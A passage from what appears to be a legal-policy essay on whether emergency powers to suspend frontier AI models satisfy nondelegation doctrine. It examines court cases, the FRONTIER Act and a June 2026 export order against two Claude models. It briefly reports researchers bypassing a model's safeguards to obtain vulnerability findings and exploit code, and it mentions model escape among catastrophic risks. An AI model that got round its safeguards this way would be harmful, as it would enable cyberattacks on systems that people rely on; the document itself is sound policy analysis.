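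The Court upheld the fund by six votes to three, and Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion. She wrote that judges look for a general policy and limits on the agency's authority, and that courts and the public should be able to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must also give more guidance when the power is larger. The word "sufficient" met the test because it set a maximum as well as a minimum, so an amount far larger than needed would not comply. The statute also specified whom the fund should serve and required the services to be essential, affordable and widely used.

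Gorsuch, now joined by Thomas and Alito, answered that Congress must set a tax's rate, or at least a cap on it. Without any change in the statute, the Commission's rate had risen from under 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to almost 37%, and its spending had nearly doubled after inflation.

Kagan replied that Gorsuch's rule would accept a law letting the Commission collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which is effectively no limit. Gorsuch conceded that such a cap would be ludicrous but thought it would still do some good, because members of Congress would have to explain to constituents why they had voted for a possible $5 trillion tax.

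I find this the most useful exchange in the case law for the first premise because the two justices applied different tests, and a statute can pass one and fail the other. Kagan asked whether the official's power had limits, while Gorsuch, much like Schoenbrod, asked whether the legislators had taken a position that voters could hold against them.

Kagan, Kavanaugh and Gorsuch all stressed context and proportion, according to commentary on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, which predicts that lower courts will develop both ideas.

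### National security and the tariff case

Kavanaugh added a concurrence that is especially relevant to AI. He wrote that the doctrine plays "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy, where the president has constitutional powers of his own and threats keep changing. Gorsuch partly agreed, accepting that delegations in foreign affairs had traditionally raised fewer problems.

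An order to suspend a model because foreign spies are stealing it would fit this exception reasonably well. An order to suspend a model because it is helping American criminals attack American banks would fit less clearly. Government lawyers would have an incentive to describe both as national security. If judges agreed, they would examine Congress's choice least closely when an official was shutting down part of a domestic business. But Kavanaugh spoke only for himself, and the steel companies won their case during a war.

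Like Mashaw, he defended delegation on democratic grounds, since voters elect the president who controls the executive agencies. He worried more about delegation to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. On this reasoning, Congress can more easily justify giving a shutdown power to the Secretary of Commerce than to an expert commission insulated from politics, even if people would trust the commission more.

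In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law did not authorize the president's tariffs. The Court based its decision on the meaning of the statute, so it did not change the nondelegation test. According to the law firm Dorsey's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update*, only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that agencies need clear authority for very important decisions.

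Delegation was a side issue in the case, but the justices disagreed about it. At the hearing, Gorsuch asked the government's lawyer what, under the government's theory, would stop Congress from abdicating its responsibilities altogether. Thomas wrote in dissent that the nondelegation doctrine does not apply to rules about private conduct in foreign trade. Root (2026) attacked that view in *In Tariffs Dissent, Clarence Thomas Embraced a Dangerous Theory of Executive Power*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. If a majority adopted Thomas's view, Congress could give officials almost unlimited discretion over exports of AI models. Export law was the basis of the June order against Anthropic's models. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, observed that the justices agree Congress should lead in some areas but disagree about when and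 how.

### What the founders accepted

Gorsuch's approach depends partly on history that historians of the period disagree about. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argued in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that the Constitution originally contained no nondelegation doctrine. In their reading, Locke and his successors objected to a legislature permanently giving away its power, but not to a grant it could supervise and take back. The paper also cites the broad powers that the earliest Congresses handed out.

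Kavanaugh's concurrence lists several laws of this kind. In 1790, for instance, Congress let officials license trade with Indian tribes under whatever rules the president prescribed. In 1794 it let the president stop ships from sailing "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require".

Ilan Wurman replied in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that the founders recognized a limit on delegation, though they disagreed about where it lay. In 1791 the House debated a proposal to let the president choose the routes for carrying mail. Some members objected that this was Congress's job, and the final act listed the routes town by town. The Alien Friends Act of 1798 let the president deport any foreigner he judged dangerous, and Madison protested that a law needs a certain amount of detail to count as a law. Wurman also thought that many of the early grants concerned matters such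 as foreign relations and public property, where the executive had always had more freedom.

Both sides have good evidence, and some of it overlaps, since Kavanaugh cites the postal act for the discretion it left to the Postmaster General. Mortenson and Wurman each filed a brief in *Consumers' Research*, but Kagan's majority opinion relied mostly on precedent.

The 1794 embargo law is the closest of these examples to a shutdown power. Congress let the president halt private business at once whenever he thought public safety required it, a vaguer standard than any in the FRONTIER Act. But he could use this power only while Congress was away, and any embargo ended fifteen days after Congress next met.

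### The Michigan governor's emergency law

State constitutions have their own versions of the doctrine, and a state court has applied one to a broad emergency statute. Michigan had two emergency laws when the pandemic began. A 1976 act let the governor declare an emergency for 28 days, after which she needed the legislature's approval to continue it. A 1945 act had no time limit.

Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency under both the 1945 and 1976 acts in March 2020. In April she asked the legislature for another 70 days, but it extended the emergency only to 30 April. On that day she ended the emergency under the 1976 act, immediately declared a new one for the same pandemic, and also relied on the 1945 act. Several medical providers and a patient whose knee replacement was canceled sued in federal court. The court asked the state's judges to interpret the state's laws.

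In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), all seven justices agreed that Governor Gretchen Whitmer could not restart the 28-day limit in the state's 1976 emergency management act by declaring a new emergency. By four votes to three, they also struck down the whole 1945 emergency powers act.

Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that standards must become more precise as a power grows in subject matter and duration. The 1945 act let the governor issue orders "to protect life and property", which could cover almost anything people do, and the orders lasted until she declared the emergency over. The only limits on what she could order were the words "reasonable" and "necessary", and he thought neither gave her any real guidance. The act failed because it combined a broad, indefinite power with vague standards. Markman's reasoning leaves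 room for a vague standard in a narrow, short-lived power, or for a broad power with detailed conditions.

Chief Justice Bridget McCormack answered that courts had only ever struck down statutes with no standards, and that this one had several. The governor could take only reasonable and necessary measures, and only in a public emergency when public safety was in danger. She thought that the terms of a law for unforeseeable emergencies could not be much more precise. In a later Michigan Supreme Court order, she complained that the majority had needed to rely heavily on Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent, which is not binding.

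McCormack had the stronger argument about precedent, since the US Supreme Court has upheld standards as loose as "public interest". But the facts show why the result was attractive. The legislature elected in 2018 had considered the emergency and set an end date, and the governor continued under authority granted by a legislature elected in 1944. If the first premise is about a real choice by the people's representatives, their choice in April 2020 was the more relevant one.

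The ruling changed less than its critics feared because within days the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under a public health statute. In 2021 the legislature repealed the 1945 act by adopting a citizens' petition, which the governor could not veto.

### Germany and the European Union

Article 80(1) of Germany's 1949 constitution, written with the Enabling Act of 1933 in mind, explicitly requires a statute that lets the government issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. The Federal Constitutional Court has also held that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, especially when they affect basic rights.

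German judges enforce limits on delegation more often than American ones. In March 2021 the Constitutional Court faulted the Federal Climate Change Act, partly because it gave the government too little direction for setting emission limits after 2030. The judges added that parliamentary approval of the government's regulation could not replace a proper statute.

The pandemic raised the same problem in Germany as in Michigan. The Infection Protection Act at first allowed "necessary protective measures", and courts began to doubt that this wording was a sufficient legal basis for months of closures. In November 2020 parliament added a list of permitted measures, so members had to vote explicitly on closing restaurants and restricting gatherings. It also added infection rates that would call for stronger measures and a normal limit of four weeks on each regulation.

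But German judges have also accepted vague laws on dangerous technology. In the *Kalkar* case of 1978, about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor, the Constitutional Court upheld a law that required whatever precautions the current state of science and technology made necessary. It reasoned that parliament had made the essential decision by allowing nuclear power, and that fixed safety figures would go out of date and protect people less well. The court also thought that parliament might have to revisit the decision if circumstances changed. A legislature could defend a loosely worded AI law in the same way, provided that it reviewed the law as circumstances changed.

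The European Union has a similar rule. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legislature must decide the essential elements of a subject itself but may let the Commission supplement or amend the rest. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on intercepting boats at sea because they gave border guards coercive powers, and granting those powers was a political choice that belonged to the legislature.

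Two years later the same court upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when the practice threatens the orderly functioning of markets. The United Kingdom had objected that this gave the regulator too much discretion. The court found enough limits in the conditions for using the power, including the requirement to review each measure at least every three months.

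### "Imminent catastrophic risk" under each test

The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

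An "imminent" catastrophic risk is then a "present or impending" one. This wording is odd because it describes when the risk exists, not when the harm would come. For example, a heavy smoker has a present risk of a cancer that may be twenty years away. Read literally, the definition makes almost any existing catastrophic risk imminent, so the word adds very little. The Act also treats some imminent risks as leaving time to warn the developer before an order, so "imminent" cannot mean "within hours".

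The phrase would still almost certainly pass the intelligible principle test because Congress has stated a policy and several boundaries. The lack of a stated probability is unlikely to matter. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a case about air pollution limits, the Supreme Court said that Congress need not specify how much of a harm is too much.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is an even closer precedent. Congress had let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily, without the usual procedure, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Court upheld this unanimously, even though people could go to prison for breaking the ban, just as they could for willfully defying an order under the FRONTIER Act. A developer might reply that drug regulators had long experience judging such hazards, and Gorsuch has stressed that a phrase with a settled meaning in one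 field may have none in another.

The result is uncertain under Gorsuch's own approach. The Secretary would be making a forecast, which is hard to describe as finding a fact. The probability threshold for a shutdown looks too important to count as a detail, because it determines which models may run. A government lawyer would probably argue instead that the power belongs to national security.

The Michigan majority would find the Act much easier to accept than the 1945 law because the Act covers one kind of product, defines the harm, and lets each order lapse unless the Secretary renews it on new findings. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit the number of renewals. If "present" risk is read literally, a Secretary could keep renewing an order for years against a model that never became more dangerous.

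German law would treat two of the Act's powers differently. Article 80 covers regulations, so it would apply to the power to raise the computing threshold, which would probably survive because the Act allows only increases and gives criteria for them. An order against one company would have to meet the general requirements of clarity and parliamentary decision. German courts have long held in police law that the worse a possible harm is, the lower the probability needed to justify acting. A German judge could read that rule into the Act's wording, whereas Congress would be leaving the judgment to the Secretary. An EU court would probably treat the power to suspend models and the definition of harm as the essential elements, find both in the statute, and uphold it as it upheld the short-selling power.

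### Passing the test and making the choice

The FRONTIER Act's delegation would therefore probably survive in court, but this is weak evidence for the first premise. American judges apply a loose test largely because they doubt their own ability to decide how much discretion is too much. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1989 that once everyone admits officials must have some discretion, the rest is a question of degree. A judge who upholds a statute for that reason has not found that Congress did its job.

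Members would have set the computing threshold, the time limit on each order, the scale of harm required, and the kinds of conduct that count. But they would have left the Secretary to decide how probable the harm must be, how soon it must come, and whether to count the costs of a shutdown. The bill requires outside assessors to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the section on emergency orders contains no such instruction.

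These gaps would matter in practice. If engineers estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model would help kill a million people this year, the expected toll would be a thousand deaths. One Secretary could find that risk "material" and suspend the model, while another could call it speculation and leave the model running. Either Secretary could defend the decision in court, but could not honestly claim that Congress had made it.

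If a statute failed the test, an agency could not make it valid by specifying the probability in regulations, because *Whitman* also established that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by choosing to limit its own power. Congress would have to put that language in the statute itself.

The legislature could set a threshold for action without claiming more precision than anyone has. One rule might let the Secretary act on a small chance of harm if the harm would be large enough, while another might let her act only if the harm was more likely than not within a month. Only the first rule would permit the suspension in the example. Officials could still shade their estimates to reach the result they wanted, but they would have to defend those estimates, and legislators would have to vote for one rule or the other. A court would probably uphold the Act with either rule, or with neither.

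## Using an old law for a new purpose: the June 2026 order against two Claude models

The argument's second premise is that the law was meant to cover the later decision. In the power-of-attorney example, this premise fails if the brother has power of attorney over the house but sells the car. Real cases are rarely so clear, because officials in a hurry look for a law that seems close enough. In June 2026 the US government wanted to restrict a new AI model but had no statute on dangerous models, so it used export law.

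Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence.

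The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June.

### How an is-informed letter works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology a company needs a licence to export. The bureau normally publishes a rule, but it can also tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without notice and comment. The letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

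According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with a public rule. The letters suit that purpose because a chip company knows who its customers are, and a rule announced months ahead would let a Chinese buyer stock up. The June letter applied the same method to two Claude models with customers all over the world.

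The letter to Anthropic also went out with less internal review than an ordinary licence decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. He said the letter came from the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments.

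### What the department kept to itself

The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain why either applied to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

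Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, in which a user asks the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a much more serious problem. He said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic later said that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report. If so, the order achieved little, since attackers could have used those models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, and the department has never published the evaluation behind the order.

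On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two of them, Obernolte and Lieu, sponsored the July bills. The members asked which tests supported the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. The questions were reasonable, but they came six days after the models went offline. A statute could have required Lutnick to answer them in writing before he signed the order, or soon after.

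The missing reasons matter for the second premise because whether a law contemplated an order depends partly on why the official gave it. The letter could have been meant to keep dangerous technology away from Russian intelligence, which Congress plainly expected the department to do. It could also have been meant to act on a judgment that a consumer product's safeguards weren't good enough, and it is much less clear that Congress expected the department to make such judgments.

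The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the letter, and reports put the list at around 100 organizations. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), which cited the Financial Times, his letter linked the end of the Fable ban to the company's promise to look for security risks itself and deal with them. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by the company's count, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but refuses more harmless coding requests.

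This may have been a sensible bargain, but an agency and one company settled between themselves what the law requires, which is close to what Lowi warned about. Another developer could not tell from the two letters how strong its own safeguards had to be.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter's legality depended largely on whether a company exports something when its model answers a foreigner's question. Export law already counts some events inside the United States as exports. If a laboratory in Texas shows controlled technology to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. But a deemed export requires a release of the technology, and a Claude user never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which stay on the company's servers.

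The department's earlier statements count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

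Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still thought the government had a plausible argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* found the argument less persuasive because the letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help build. The regulations also exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it, so the mere possibility of copying a model seems a weak basis for control.

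The letter's scope is harder to defend than its theory of exports. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered nearly every foreigner in the world, even software developers in Canada. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports of the models' hacking ability gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence, but called the worldwide ban "without precedent".

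The 2018 Congress may well have contemplated controls on AI. It included a section on emerging technologies because members expected new ones, and within months of the Act the department sought public comment on a list of candidates that included artificial intelligence. Members who voted for the Act, which was part of the annual defense bill, would probably have recognized an order keeping an AI model from the Russian army as a use of it, but probably not an order that took a product with hundreds of millions of potential users off the American market.

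The government can reply, correctly as a matter of law, that the letter did not require Anthropic to shut off its American customers and that the company chose to do so. But Anthropic could obey the letter in time only by switching the models off, and officials who had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the company could have asked whether it was able to separate Americans from everyone else. Voters would reasonably conclude that the government took the models away.

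### What a court could have reviewed

Most federal orders are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned basis. But the export statute, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts the department's export-control functions from the Act's notice and hearing requirements and its judicial review provisions. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on the Act to argue that the order lacked evidence or treated the company worse than its competitors.

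A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers under the statute. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court recognized both claims under an earlier export law with a similar exemption, and relied partly on their availability to reject a nondelegation challenge to that law. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court made the second claim very hard to win. It said such a claim succeeds only when an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. No statute specifically prohibits the department from treating access to an AI model as an export.

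The only known lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The company argued that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It also claimed that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind many American sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

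Legion dropped the case in early July, after the department had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, so the department could send another letter on the same theory. A short emergency order can easily escape review this way, and the shorter it is, the less anyone gains by continuing to sue.

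Anthropic itself did not sue over the June order. It complied the same day, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted the government to do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that the June order did not meet that description. The company has a commercial interest in a predictable process, but it also accepted the main power that the July bills would create. From outside the company, Rozenshtein similarly argued that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards.

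### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic already had reason to distrust the government's choice of laws. In February, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. That label suits a supplier that might sabotage the equipment it sells, but Anthropic is an American company that had openly refused to drop two limits on military use of its product.

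Anthropic sued in March. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled on 27 August that the designation was illegal. Lin found no "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing them. In the terms of the second premise, the Pentagon had used a power that Congress approved for stopping saboteurs against a critic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin also called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

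The government did better in a narrower case that Anthropic brought in Washington. A divided federal appeals panel there held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The government has a stronger claim to discretion when choosing its own suppliers than when punishing a company, but the two results still leave officials some room to use the label in the next dispute.

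The designation affects how people read the June letter. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right about Anthropic. None of this proves that Lutnick had a bad motive, and the Amazon report gave him a real event to respond to, but without published reasons he had little to show people who suspected him.

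### A voluntary review with a letter behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Because the order was an instruction to agencies, it could not require companies to take part.

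The June letter made the arrangement look less voluntary. At the House hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5, that it was limiting a launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported that OpenAI had called the reviews of its model unsustainable.

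Together, the executive order and the threat of a letter work somewhat like a licence requirement, though Congress has not voted for the reviews or the requirement. The main difference is that a company refused a licence can usually find out what standard it failed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained at the hearing that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Cooperating with the government does not guarantee that a company will avoid a letter. Anthropic worked with it for weeks on testing Fable 5 before the launch and still received the letter three days afterward.

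### Justice Jackson's three categories

Lawyers usually analyze disputes about executive power with a scheme from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The scheme sorts presidential actions by how they relate to what Congress has done.

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president has all his own power plus whatever Congress can give him. A court will rarely stop him.
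2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set other procedures for taking over private property. The other justices in the majority wrote their own opinions, but Jackson's has become the usual starting point.

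Government lawyers would put the June letter in the first category, since it cited a statute. If answering a prompt is not an export, however, the statute does not apply and the order needs another basis. The Remote Access Security Act might then push the order toward the third category, as Congress's refusal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants counted against Truman. But the comparison is imperfect, because Congress rejected the seizure power outright, whereas one house has passed the remote-access bill and the other has not acted. A judge could reasonably place the order in the twilight zone, where the president's authority over foreign affairs would help justify restricting users abroad but would hardly help justify restricting users in the United States.

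The choice of statute also matters greatly for democratic authority because, under Jackson's categories, an official who finds a statute with suitable wording moves from the weakest position to the strongest. This is true even if the legislators who wrote it had something else in mind. The first category includes implied authorization, so it does not by itself prevent this.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

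Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authority from Congress for an agency's most important decisions, which limits how far the agency can stretch an old law. During the pandemic, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions under a 1944 law that let it take measures against disease such as fumigation and pest extermination. It argued that people left homeless would spread the virus. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the ban by six votes to three, saying that Congress would have to specifically authorize such a power.

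The doctrine comes close to the second premise, because it requires both words that could be read to grant this power and evidence that Congress meant to grant it. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plant emissions, objected that Congress often uses broad language so that an agency can respond to big new problems. Her point applies well to the emerging-technology section of the 2018 Act, since Congress could hardly have named Mythos 5 in it. If an agency could use broad words only for problems Congress had already seen, such a section would be nearly useless.

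Justices who favor the doctrine would answer that AI was foreseeable in 2018, but that a power to withdraw AI products from general use was important enough that Congress would have debated it, and nobody did. For the June order, the government has a fairly strong argument that Congress contemplated the kind of danger involved, but a weak argument that it contemplated the remedy.

The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, also concerned a new use of an old law. The 1977 emergency powers law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after he declares an emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted that no earlier president had read it that way in nearly half a century.

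The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. No majority has therefore decided whether the doctrine limits export controls.

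An order against an AI model would probably divide the justices in a similar way. Three would look for clear words about AI or remote access. Three others would ask whether "export" and "release" normally describe answering a question, and the department's own opinions on cloud software would weigh against the government. The dissenters in the tariff case would be the most likely to side with the government, provided that the order looked like foreign policy. The government would have a better chance if the order covered only China and Russia, and a worse one if it took the model off the American market.

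The lack of precedent is weaker evidence against this order than it was against the tariffs. Presidents had imports to tax ever since the 1977 law passed, while no model like Mythos 5 existed in 2018. But cloud software did exist then, and the department had told companies that using it remotely was not an export.

The tariff ruling came about a year after the first tariffs under the 1977 law, and the Hugging Face attack lasted three days. If officials use a general statute in an AI emergency, a court will almost certainly rule on that use after the emergency has ended. During the emergency, an official acting in good faith cannot be sure that her order is lawful, and a developer with good lawyers may be tempted to challenge it.

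### Making one procedure exclusive

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, would make the Act's emergency procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would require the Secretary to give reasons and let courts review final orders for arbitrariness. Courts could not read another law as authorizing such limits unless that law expressly mentioned section 8. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Obernolte introduced the bill five weeks after he signed the letter to Lutnick, so the clause is probably in part a response to the June order.

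In Jackson's terms, the clause would move a similar order from the first category to the third. It would also give a challenger a specific statutory prohibition that the department had violated, which a challenger to the June order lacked. The developer can sue "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the export statute's exemption from ordinary court review should not block the suit.

Congress has tried this before with mixed results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made its own procedures and the criminal wiretap laws the only lawful means of electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without the required court orders. When *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, the Justice Department argued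 that Congress had implicitly permitted it by authorizing force against al-Qaeda, and that the president had the power anyway. In 2008 Congress amended the law so that only an express authorization would count. The FRONTIER Act includes that requirement from the start, but the surveillance program had run for about four years before the public heard of it.

It is unclear whether the clause would have covered the June order. The order clearly limited the deployment of a model, and both models probably passed the computing threshold. If so, only the ground for the order is in doubt. The letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence and did not mention catastrophic risk. If the stated ground were decisive, the clause would not have applied to the order.

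The clause does allow a court to look further, because it covers an action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have pointed to Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon, since help with one is among the dangers in the Act's definition. The loose wording of "imminent" would give the Secretary more discretion under the emergency power, but here it would help the developer, because it brings more orders within the exclusive procedure.

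### Stating a different ground

An official who wanted to avoid section 8 could claim that the danger was below the Act's thresholds, such as $1 billion in damage. Suppose Lutnick had written that Fable 5 might help criminals steal $200 million from banks abroad. That would not be a catastrophic risk under the Act, so he could have used the export law, which allows secrecy and limits court review. If he had feared a $2 billion theft, he would have had to use section 8, which requires reasons and gives the developer a hearing. The clause would therefore place stricter procedural requirements on the government when a model is more dangerous.

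He could also claim a different kind of danger. Officials might say that they were protecting the model's weights from spies, enforcing sanctions or choosing military suppliers, and sometimes this would be true. A judge would then have to determine their real motive, which courts can do. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Judge Lin looked behind the Pentagon's stated reason in much the same way. But the judges in the census case had the department's internal documents, and Lin's final ruling came more than five months after Anthropic sued, while the June order lasted only 18 days.

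The bill would require the court to set a schedule within ten days, which should help, but it gives the right to sue only to a frontier developer "against which such an action is directed". Legion, the one company that challenged the June order, could not have used it. If an order were addressed to Amazon as the owner of the servers, even Anthropic might have to argue that it was the target. A developer also depends on the government for contracts, export licences and goodwill, and may prefer to settle privately, as Anthropic seems to have done. The clause would also do little about informal pressure, because making a request unenforceable changes nothing when officials never meant to enforce it in court.

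Congress could close most of the gap by focusing more on an order's effects than on the reasons officials give for it. For example, it could require any order that would foreseeably stop Americans from using a frontier model to be issued under section 8, whatever the stated ground. This would have covered the June order if a court agreed that officials should have foreseen the complete shutdown. But the government sometimes has good reasons to cut off Americans' access under other laws. A court might need to block a model that a company had built with stolen trade secrets, and sanctions might have to cover a developer that a hostile government had secretly bought.

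A narrower option is to leave the export law available but require any is-informed letter about a frontier model to state its factual basis, go to the committees of Congress within days, and lapse after a few weeks unless the department publishes a rule. Officials could still choose the export law for honest reasons but would gain much less by choosing it dishonestly. The bill as introduced contains neither option, so a future Secretary could still send a letter like Lutnick's, as long as she did not describe the danger as catastrophic.

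## Fixed rules or official judgement

The argument's third premise is that the law's conditions constrain the official who decides. A legislature can write those conditions as a rule, like a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, or as a standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule usually constrains an official more tightly, but one that Congress writes in 2026 may be a poor fit for the models of 2029.

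### What it costs to decide in advance

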